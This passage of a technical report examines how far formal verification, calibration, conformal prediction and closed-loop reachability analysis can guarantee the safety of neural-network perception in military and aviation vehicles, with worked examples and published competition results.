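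Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes on ordinary images. The 2026 competition included such networks, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One, trained for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the right answer robust for 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design labels 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35.5%. A customer is unlikely to accept a detector that is wrong 43% of the time, even if many of its answers come with proofs. Verification can also be slow. With a wider network, 14% of the queries at 2/255 were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

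### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. In 2026 the competition's organisers counted 955 incorrect results from Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. The count includes counterexamples that a tool reported but did not supply in valid form, so not all of these results are false proofs. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, and PyRAT, which came third, had no incorrect results. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

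A verifier with a clean record may still have made errors that nobody caught, because a false proof comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample or the benchmark's designer knew the answer beforehand. On the small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than the overall winner. On the CIFAR-100 images, it reported only 35 proofs to the winner's 127. The transformer benchmark can't show whether ACT has a better method for transformers or reported false proofs, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with counterexamples. They warn that it may therefore not expose unsound verifiers.

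For this reason, other benchmarks contain counterexamples that their designers hid. On one such set of 60 queries, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and PyRAT found only seven, so a tool's failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs would matter more to a certification authority than settling a few per cent more queries.

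A correct proof about a network can fail to hold on the computer that runs it, because most verifiers model exact arithmetic, while computers round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and then the same again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A detector that reports a person when the score is above 100.5 would do so only with the second order. Real processors keep many more digits, but a network does millions of additions, and different processors may do them in a different order.

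Kaulen and colleagues saw this happen when they ran the same counterexamples on different hardware. The outputs differed, and some inputs broke the property on one computer but not on another. Allowing a tolerance of one millionth when checking the counterexamples raised the number of incorrect results in 2025 from 62 to 495, mostly because of one tool that bases its "proofs" on sampling. In 2026, the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs and fixed the software that decides whether a counterexample is valid. They acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how a computer runs the network.

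Engineers can reduce the problem of rounding errors by proving a tighter bound than they need. In the example, y never exceeds 2 and the limit is 2.5, so errors of a millionth don't matter. A verifier can also include rounding in its bounds, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors. For a military vehicle, the safest course is probably to repeat the borderline checks on the vehicle's own processor, since developers often compress a network before installing it, which produces a different network.

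### A statistical certificate

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the weights at all. It adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning answer on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then that answer can't change for any image within a radius

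R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula is derived from the worst case. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies give "person". In the worst case, a flat boundary separates "person" from "no person". For 90% of the copies to fall on the "person" side, the image must be 1.28σ from the boundary. If an attacker moves the image straight towards the boundary, "person" keeps its majority until the image reaches it. Any other arrangement with the same p allows at least as much movement. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that the guarantee is tight, so p alone can't justify a larger radius.

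The radius measures the total change to the image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. A total change of 0.64 could alter a single value by 0.64 or, if spread evenly, every value by 0.0016, which is less than half a brightness step.

Engineers can't run the detector on every possible noisy copy of an image, so they estimate p from a sample. If 100 copies all give "person", they can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/100), or 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 for σ = 0.5. Using 10,000 copies takes 100 times as much computing and, if they all give "person", about doubles the radius, to 1.6. At the supply vehicle's ten images a second, even 100 copies of each image would mean running the detector 1,000 times a second. At 99.9% confidence per image, as many as one certificate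 every 100 seconds, on average, could be wrong.

Smoothing works with any classifier, whatever its size or design, provided it copes with noise. Cohen and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when no other certification method had proved feasible there. For 49% of the images, their classifier was right and was certified to stay right under any change smaller than 0.5. The certificate applies only to the majority vote, so it doesn't cover a vehicle that runs the network once per image.

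### What a proof covers

Local robustness means that an answer stays the same, whether or not it is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore uses smoothing, normally a defence, to measure the strength of an attack. The measure is the radius within which the smoothed classifier is certified to keep giving the attacker's chosen answer. Ordinary mistakes can be robust too. The toy detector from earlier provably never detects a soldier who is lying down, so its wrong answer of "no person" is robust to any change of brightness.

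Competition queries avoid this difficulty by starting from a correctly labelled image, but the proof then covers only that image and its close neighbours. Engineers could prove a network robust around each of 10,000 test images and still have no guarantee for another image, which may be more than ε away from all of them. An image of a new type of enemy vehicle is certain to be that far away, because the test set contained no pictures of it.

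The proof doesn't cover fog either. A simple model of fog mixes each pixel with a uniform grey. If 70% of the original brightness remains and the fog has a brightness of 0.8, the brightness of a dark boot rises from 0.1 to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. That is a change of about 54 steps out of 255, while the proofs for the CIFAR-10 networks above covered changes of at most 8 steps.

Engineers can define X differently, for example as all the images that such a formula produces as the fog thickens. VNN-COMP has similar benchmarks, including one in which a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits. Six tools settled all 72 queries in that benchmark. In another, the camera moves, and the winner settled 99 of 100 queries. However, the camera movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which the supply vehicle covers in little more than a microsecond at 8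 metres per second. A proof about generated images also applies to real ones only to the extent that the generator reproduces them accurately. Real fog is patchy, scatters headlights and wets the lens, and a proof about the formula doesn't cover these effects.

A verifier also will not detect a wrong specification. Even if engineers prove that the supply vehicle's detector keeps finding each standing person in the test set under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel, the vehicle still does not stop for soldiers lying flat.

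## Can a perception model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer on the US Air Force staff, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (carried in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep*, 2021), one sensor first gave the program oblique views of a single surface-to-surface missile, then another gave it near-overhead views of several missiles. Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident, and he blamed the training data.

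Simpson gave these figures in a talk, and the article omits the number of images and the type of model. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the drop may not be due to the angle alone. In 2026 Air Force Times repeated the 25% as the program's accuracy "in real conditions", which goes further than the original account. The case is too old to show how accurate current models are. It does show why accuracy and confidence need separate checks, since a planner who relied on the 90% would have been wrong three times out of four.

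### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. To check this, engineers sort the outputs into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

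Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N the total. The table shows 1,000 outputs from an imaginary vehicle classifier.

| Average confidence | Outputs | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.05. If the Air Force program attached 90% confidence to every output and 25% were right, its ECE was 0.65.

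A detector can have a low ECE even when its confidence gives no indication of which answers are wrong. The supply vehicle's detector that attached 99% confidence to every answer has an ECE of only 0.003. Researchers therefore also measure how well uncertainty ranks errors, by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect ranking gives 1, while guessing gives 0.5, as does the detector with constant confidence.

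The usual measure for detectors that draw boxes, detection expected calibration error (ECE), has a serious gap. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) explains that detection ECE compares confidence with precision, the share of reported boxes that match a real object. A missed person has no box, so the miss does not enter the calculation.

The supply vehicle most needs the probability that the track ahead is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that object detectors don't output this probability, so engineers have nothing to recalibrate. Combining per-pixel probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If each pixel has a 0.999 probability of being empty and an engineer treats the pixels as independent, the probability that a region of 1,000 pixels is empty is 0.999^1000, or 0.37. For 10,000 pixels of equally bare gravel, it is 0.00005.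 In the paper, correcting this for boxes of one size cut the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002, but the error on boxes of other sizes was about as bad as before.

### Where the estimates come from

Temperature scaling is the cheapest correction. A network that chooses between "person" and "no person" computes a score z and converts it to a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T))

The temperature, T, is normally 1. A score of 2.2 then gives 0.90, but with T = 2 it gives 0.75. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled images the network did not train on. On the vehicle, this adds one division per score. It doesn't change any answer or, with two classes, the order of the confidences, so it can't single out a suspect image. It adds no information about epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of knowledge. If the Air Force engineers had fitted T to the oblique images,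 on which the program did well, the 90% would probably have barely changed.

A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, like the four whose disagreement about the snow suit revealed epistemic uncertainty. Their average answer serves as the confidence. An ensemble of five needs five times the memory and computing of a single network, so processing ten images a second takes 50 network runs a second, which may be too much for a small drone. The extra computing often improves calibration. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that, on driving images with added corruption, ensembles often had lower calibration error than a network made up of specialised sub-networks, although that network was better at separating certain from uncertain answers.

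Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, the network gives a slightly different answer each time it processes the same image, and the spread of the answers is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The vehicle stores only one network, but running it 20 times per image at ten images a second means 200 runs a second. All the runs also use a network from a single training run, so their mistakes are likely to overlap more than those of separately trained networks.

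Evidential networks need only one pass. For each of K classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence e, which is zero or more. With α = e + 1 for each class and S the sum of the α values, the probability of a class and the uncertainty are

p = α/S
u = K/S

With two classes, "person" and "no person", the network might output evidence of 9 for each when it sees the grainy blob that might be a fence post. Then S = 20, p = 0.5 and u = 0.1, so the evidence is plentiful but evenly divided. For the snow suit it should output almost no evidence, which gives p close to 0.5 and u close to 1. In principle, p therefore expresses the aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise, and u the epistemic. But u is itself learned from the training data. Training can teach the network to output little evidence for the kinds of error that occur in those data, but it does not guarantee a high u for a snow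 suit, because the data contain none.

### A set of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction works with any trained model. It outputs a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, provided new data resemble the calibration data. For example, engineers could require a vehicle classifier's set to contain the right label at least 90% of the time.

The engineers collect 99 labelled images that the classifier did not train on. Each image's score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. If the classifier gave "truck" a probability of 0.8 for an image of a truck, that image scores 0.2. The engineers take the 90th smallest score as the threshold, say 0.7. For a new image, the output is the set of labels with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3. If the classifier gives 0.55 for "truck", 0.35 for "tank" and 0.10 for "bus",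 the set contains "truck" and "tank".

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) justifies choosing the 90th score with an argument about ranks. The true label of the new image also has a score, which is still unknown. If the 100 images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the probability that it is among the 90 smallest is 90/100. In general, for n calibration images and an error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

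The argument does not depend on the quality of the classifier, so a poor classifier still achieves 90% coverage, but it has to list more labels. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), three versions of the method reached a median coverage of 90% on aerial images, and applying temperature scaling first made the label sets smaller.

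The method also extends to boxes, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes for aircraft approaching a runway. In a simple version, the score is how many pixels an object extends beyond its predicted box. If the 90th smallest score is 6 pixels, engineers enlarge every box by 6 pixels on each side. Enlarging boxes does not help when the detector misses an object entirely.

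The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. A particular set of 99 images typically gives coverage about 3 percentage points above or below 90%, and with 1,000 images the difference is about 1 point. The images also have to be separate examples, so 99 consecutive frames from one drive may provide little more information than a handful of independent images.

Coverage is also an average over the kinds of object. Suppose 90% of the people in the data are standing and the sets cover 95% of them, while the other 10% are lying down and the sets cover only 45% of them. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the guarantee holds. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested methods on small photographs, 10% of them corrupted. Every method reached 90% coverage overall, but the standard one covered less than 90% of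 the images on which the original classifier was unreliable.

Engineers can calibrate each class separately, which takes at least 9 examples per class for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99%. With fewer, the prediction set has to include every label. For a rare enemy vehicle, even 99 independent images may be hard to get. Calibrating the class "person" separately also doesn't guarantee coverage for soldiers who are lying down, unless engineers treat them as a separate group.

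### When conditions change

Under distribution shift, the new images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images, so the coverage guarantee does not hold. A change in the mix of objects is enough to cause this, even if each kind of object looks the same as before. If half the people in the example are lying down, coverage falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports such a loss of coverage when the images came from a new domain. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from that domain restored coverage. For an armed force, this would mean collecting and labelling about 1,000 images in the new theatre before relying on the prediction sets there.

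Weighted conformal prediction tries to avoid this by giving the old calibration images different weights. Suppose 90 of the 99 were taken at noon and 9 at dusk, but half of the vehicle's missions will be at dusk. Each noon image gets a weight of 0.5/(90/99) = 0.55 and each dusk image 0.5/(9/99) = 5.5. Engineers then set the threshold so that 90% of the total weight, including that of the new image, lies at or below it. This corrects for a change in the proportions of noon and dusk images, but the engineers must know or estimate the new proportions, and dusk images must look as they did before. The threshold is also less certain because nine images now carry half the weight. Weighting cannot correct for conditions that are missing from the calibration set, such as snow.

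*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested related methods on mixtures of 26 domains in varying proportions. Standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target in some mixtures, while three adaptive algorithms met it in all. One of the three was designed for the worst case and covered far more than it needed to, which usually means the prediction sets are too large to be much use. The test mixtures were drawn from known domains, which are easier to handle than an unfamiliar theatre.

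Online adaptive versions adjust the error setting α after each prediction instead:

new α = old α + γ(0.1 − miss)

The miss is 1 if the set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when one prediction in ten misses, so in the long run coverage approaches 90% even if conditions keep changing. However, the system has to find out the true answer soon after each prediction. That works for predicting where a walking person will be in one second, since the camera soon shows where they went. It doesn't work for deciding whether a shape on the track is a person, because the vehicle may never learn that it was wrong. The misses can also cluster just after conditions change, before α has adjusted. (If a controller acts on the sets, its actions can cause further shift.)

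### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data, so that the vehicle can treat the network's answers for them as unreliable. A typical method compares images by their features, the numbers that the network computes from an image before its final answer. It flags a new image if its features are far from those of all the training images.

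In *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI*, a talk about research at SRI International, Jha says that there are many such scores and that each works for different kinds of unfamiliar input. Adding them together can fail, because if an unfamiliar image raises one score by 1 and lowers another by 1, the sum stays the same. Jha describes testing each score separately, with a limit on the overall rate of false alarms. The tests use the same rank argument as conformal prediction. If 2 of 99 familiar images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. A simple rule for two scores is to flag the image if either p-value is at most 0.025, which keeps false alarms on familiar images at or below 5%.

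At ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds. Reducing that to one every ten minutes requires a rate of 1 in 6,000. The simple rule then requires a p-value of 1 in 12,000, so engineers need about 12,000 calibration images. Even then, the guarantee limits only false alarms, and the method may still miss any particular unfamiliar object.

Unfamiliarity can also be used to adjust confidence. Beemelmanns and colleagues measure how typical each detected object's features are and adjust the temperature accordingly, so the correction varies between objects. On nuScenes, a collection of city driving data, they report better calibration than standard methods with both cameras and laser scanners, in ordinary and shifted conditions. But they measure typicality for objects the network has proposed, which may not include a person it treats as background.

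Errors are harder to detect when the input looks familiar. In the toy detector from the first section, a sun-warmed rock and a soldier lying down have identical features (h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0) if both are under a metre tall and have a warmth of 0.9. If the training data contained such rocks, a method based on these features would classify the soldier as familiar. No threshold can separate the two, because the network has already discarded the difference between them.

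An enemy can cause the same problem deliberately. Reifschneider (*When appearance and motion disagree*, 2026) studies uncrewed attack boats disguised as fishing or pleasure craft. A camera can label such a boat as harmless, so Reifschneider compares the label with the boat's motion on radar. Other familiar-looking errors involve an ordinary object in the wrong place or at the wrong size. Jha's group looks for these by checking how the objects in a scene relate to one another.

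### Results on overhead images, drones and roads

The Air Force figures come from one program, but Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a controlled experiment, reported in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained a simple final layer for each of 16 image encoders (networks that turn an image into features) on four sets of satellite and aerial images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

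Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest, where cloud covers the whole image. Low accuracy is expected at the highest level, but confidence should have fallen too. For the encoders pre-trained on satellite or aerial images, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.034 on clean images to 0.400 at the middle level. It was still 0.403 after temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images. Encoders pre-trained on ordinary photographs had a lower ECE of 0.241 at the middle level, but temperature scaling did not help them either.

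Ensembles of five final layers reduced the error somewhat at the middle level but, for one encoder, increased it at the highest level. All five layers shared an encoder, so their predictions could differ only in how they used the same features. Separately trained networks might do better. A Gaussian process final layer, which estimates a range of possible functions instead of a single one, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

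Discarding each model's answers on the 10% of images where it was least confident improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as the corruption became more severe. Many errors remained because the models were often confident when they were wrong. Choosing the model with the best calibration on clean images would not have helped much, because the models' calibration rankings on clean images and at the middle level of cloud were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.07). The clouds were artificial and the encoders stayed fixed, so real weather or further training could give different numbers.

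Evidential networks' uncertainty estimates were also disappointing in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026). One experiment used video, sound and radio signals to decide whether a drone was present. The test covered 1,320 quarter-second segments from 33 clips, with noise added to the video and sound. Averaging the outputs of evidential networks gave 97.2% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for the best conventional combination. But the evidential uncertainty value, u, scored 0.880 for ranking errors, while a standard measure that uses only the class probabilities scored 0.942.

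The same averaged network had an ECE of 0.254, even though its ranking was good. Only 3% of its answers were wrong, so nearly all of this calibration error must have been underconfidence. Temperature scaling lowered the conventional combination's ECE to 0.057, but its ranking stayed at 0.496, no better than guessing. An operator who wants to know which alarms to check would probably prefer the averaged network, despite its worse calibration. The comparison is uncertain because the errors came from only a few clips.

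In another experiment, the researchers tried to use u to remove false detections from the output of a thermal drone detector. The filter removed 17 correct detections and one false one. There were only five or six false detections across all 50 video sequences, too few to show how well u identifies them in general. The filter was more helpful in the complete system, which also tracks drones from frame to frame. It reduced the number of drone-free frames in which the system drew a box, usually from the tracker, from 290 to 117. But tracking accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.562 to 0.547, and the same system with a conventional detector and no filter did better on both measures, with 80 such frames and an accuracy of 0.572.

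On roads, better calibration doesn't necessarily mean better perception. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on street images with added fog in which recalibration improved the confidence values, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Thresholds chosen in clear weather do not guarantee any particular miss rate in fog. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that a detector in a new domain can also be underconfident, and that the calibration error can vary with an object's class, size or position. A single temperature correction can't fix all of these errors.

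A good confidence estimate is useful only if the vehicle responds sensibly to it. Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems*, studied a drone that aligns its heading with a ground vehicle. If the system repeated its last command whenever confidence was low, the command could become badly out of date. Moving part of the way towards each new prediction worked much better. For example, if the last command was 10 degrees and a low-confidence prediction is 30 degrees, moving one fifth of the way gives a new command of 14 degrees.

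Given these results, the field most needs an error estimate that stays reliable in conditions for which nobody has labelled images. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition with imaging radar, also lists uncertainty estimates and the handling of unfamiliar inputs among the field's future tasks. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using changes in a network's features instead of its stated confidence. That may detect cloud and noise, but the rock and the soldier show that it can't detect everything, so part of the evidence should come from a sensor with different weaknesses. Testers would also need to evaluate such an estimate on real shifts and count complete misses, which detection ECE ignores. For the supply vehicle, they would test how often the estimated error is high when a soldier is lying on the track and the detector hasn't been trained on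 such images.

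## Can a proof cover a whole vehicle that steers by camera?

The proofs and error estimates described so far concern one output at a time. A vehicle acts on thousands of outputs during a journey, so to prove that it stays on the track, engineers have to analyse the network, the vehicle's motion and the surroundings together as a closed loop.

### Collision avoidance over a whole encounter

The proofs about ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks for uncrewed aircraft, each cover a single advisory. Even if a network correctly commands a turn, the aircraft may turn too slowly, or a later advisory may undo the turn. Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analysed whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

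The analysis makes the system's task easier by assuming that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft receiving advisories follows each one exactly and at once. Real encounters are harder, but a system that is unsafe under these assumptions can't be proved safe without them.

Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the networks on them instead of analysing the networks' weights. They then worked backwards from all the near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other, after dividing them into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, a program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the last advisory was, for example, a weak left turn. It kept only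 the earlier positions from which the networks would have given that advisory, then repeated the calculation for the second before. If no positions remain, nothing can lead to that set of near-collisions. If the program gets back to positions more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path to a near-collision.

It usually found one in under a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such cases on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the system turned it back into that path.

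Most of the failures the researchers found involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When they restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they could prove the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision. The proof checks for collisions once a second and applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in flight.

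Simulation would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically, and found about seven collisions in total. The aircraft steered by the networks never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those collisions. However, a counterexample does not show how often such an encounter occurs. The networks also came from an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about the current ACAS Xu.

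### Why the computed set grows

Bak and Tran's method is a form of reachability analysis, which computes every state a system could reach. The more common form runs forwards. Engineers start with a set of possible states, compute all the states that could follow one step later, and repeat. If none of these states is unsafe, the system is safe for that number of steps.

The exact set soon becomes too complicated to store, so most tools replace it with a simpler, larger one. This over-approximation is sound, but the excess can accumulate. Let x be the supply vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of the track, and suppose that at each step it steers back by half of that distance:

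new x = x − 0.5x

If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. A crude interval calculation treats the position and the correction as unrelated, so it subtracts any value between −0.5 and 0.5 from any value between −1 and 1 and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5. After five steps, the computed range extends 7.6 metres to each side, although the vehicle is within about 3 centimetres of the centre.

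Smaller starting sets reduce the excess. For x between 0.9 and 1, the same calculation gives 0.40 to 0.55, close to the true 0.45 to 0.50, but engineers must then follow many more sets. They can also combine several operations into one formula, here new x = 0.5x, which removes the excess. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) applied this idea to an aircraft taxiing by camera. It reports that, in one test on a coarse grid, neither the baseline nor an analysis of one step at a time could prove safety at 3 seconds, but analysing two steps together could. The aircraft and its controller were the same in all three analyses, so a failed proof is not evidence of danger.

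### No formula for the camera

The ACAS Xu networks receive a handful of numbers, such as distance and speed, whereas TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, receives camera images. It uses them to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway in metres and its heading relative to the line in degrees. A controller then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft back to the line.

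For a reachability analysis, engineers need to know which images the camera might take from each position. Geometry determines where the line appears, but the image also depends on light, rain, skid marks and dirt on the lens. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established mathematical model describes the range of images a system might encounter in the real world.

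Geometry can supply part of such a proof. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) map the vehicle's state to a bounded set of images for use with existing reachability tools. They tested the method on benchmark control problems. It is better suited to changes of view than to skid marks or rain, which the vehicle's position does not determine.

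### A generated runway

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using grey images of only 8 by 16 pixels. They replaced the camera with a second network that generates these images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that stand for other variation, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Connecting the two networks produces one with four inputs instead of 128, which is few enough for existing verification tools.

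Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, used a verifier to find the range of steering commands in each cell, and calculated which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a small enough heading error. An aircraft that starts within 10 metres of the centre, with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive for some cells near the edge in which the aircraft points outwards.

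These guarantees hold only for images that the generator can produce. To see how much it left out, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. One version of the generator did badly because it apparently drew only the gaps between the dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out the dashes. They chose a better version, but narrowed its two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8 because the extremes produced flawed images. This was sensible, but it also removed images from the proof. Since the comparison used the training images, it can't reveal weather or times of day missing from them, which Katz and colleagues left for future work.

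### A table of misreadings

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, left images out of the proof. They ran Boeing's TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, sorted its estimates into classes and counted how often it confused one class with another. These counts form a confusion matrix, shown here for the three heading classes.

| True class | Read as 0 | Read as 1 | Read as 2 | Correct |
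|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| 1 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| 2 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

Each row gives the probability of each possible reading. If the true class is 2, the controller receives the right class 51.6% of the time and class 0 another 37.7%. The position readings are just as uneven. In the model code printed in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), position class 1 is read correctly 96.2% of the time and class 0 only 31.9%. An overall accuracy figure would not show this unevenness, which matters because a controller that receives wrong classes mainly at one side of the taxiway may behave very differently from one whose errors are spread evenly.

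Păsăreanu and colleagues combined these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to form a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from any one to any other. A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that take the aircraft more than 8 metres from the centre line, which is off the taxiway, or to a heading error of more than 35 degrees. The size of the chain depends on the number of classes rather than the number of weights or pixels, so the method works for a 24-layer network and colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, far larger than the generated 8-by-16 images.

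The trade-off is that the result is a probability that depends on the test images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from the conditions of use and that those conditions don't change. They can calculate a confidence interval for the risk, which accounts for the limited number of images but not for whether they represent the conditions of use.

### Two errors in a row

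The chain also models each misreading as independent of the previous one. Suppose a vehicle leaves its lane after two wrong readings in a row, and 2% of its readings are wrong. At ten images a second, it takes 500 readings in 50 seconds of driving.

If errors are independent, the probability that the next two readings are both wrong is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

The probability of avoiding this 500 times is (1 − 0.0004)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.82, so the risk of leaving the lane is about 18%.

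Now suppose that an error is followed by another half the time, perhaps because the same patch of glare is still in view. For the overall error rate to remain 2%, a correct reading must be followed by an error with a probability q that satisfies

0.98q + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.02

This gives q = 0.0102. After a correct reading, the next two are both wrong with probability 0.0102 × 0.5 = 0.0051. The probability of avoiding this 500 times is (1 − 0.0051)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.08, and the risk is about 92%. (Both calculations treat every step as if it followed a correct reading. Exact ones give 17.8% and 92.1%.)

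The confusion matrix is the same whether errors are independent or half of them repeat on the next image, so engineers can tell the two cases apart only by testing on consecutive images. In 10,000 consecutive images, they should find about 4 adjacent pairs of errors in the first case and about 100 in the second. They could then add a state to the chain to record whether the last reading was wrong.

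Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a safeguard that has the same problem. The aircraft checks each image against rules extracted from the network and takes another if it fails. In their data, 17.9% of images failed. If failures were independent, three in a row would occur 0.6% of the time, but in fog the second and third images will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

### Bounds on perception error

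Another approach, which avoids probabilities, is to work out how large perception errors can get before the vehicle becomes unsafe. Researchers call this limit a perception contract. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) derives it from the safety requirement.

The supply vehicle on its track shows how. Let e be the error in its reading of x, so that it steers by half of x + e:

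new x = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e

The vehicle must stay within 1 metre of the centre. When it is at the centre, its position reading can be wrong by up to 2 metres either way. At the right-hand edge, where x = 1, the reading can be up to 3 metres too far to the right but only 1 metre too far to the left. If every reading is within these limits, the vehicle stays on the track, even if many readings in a row are wrong.

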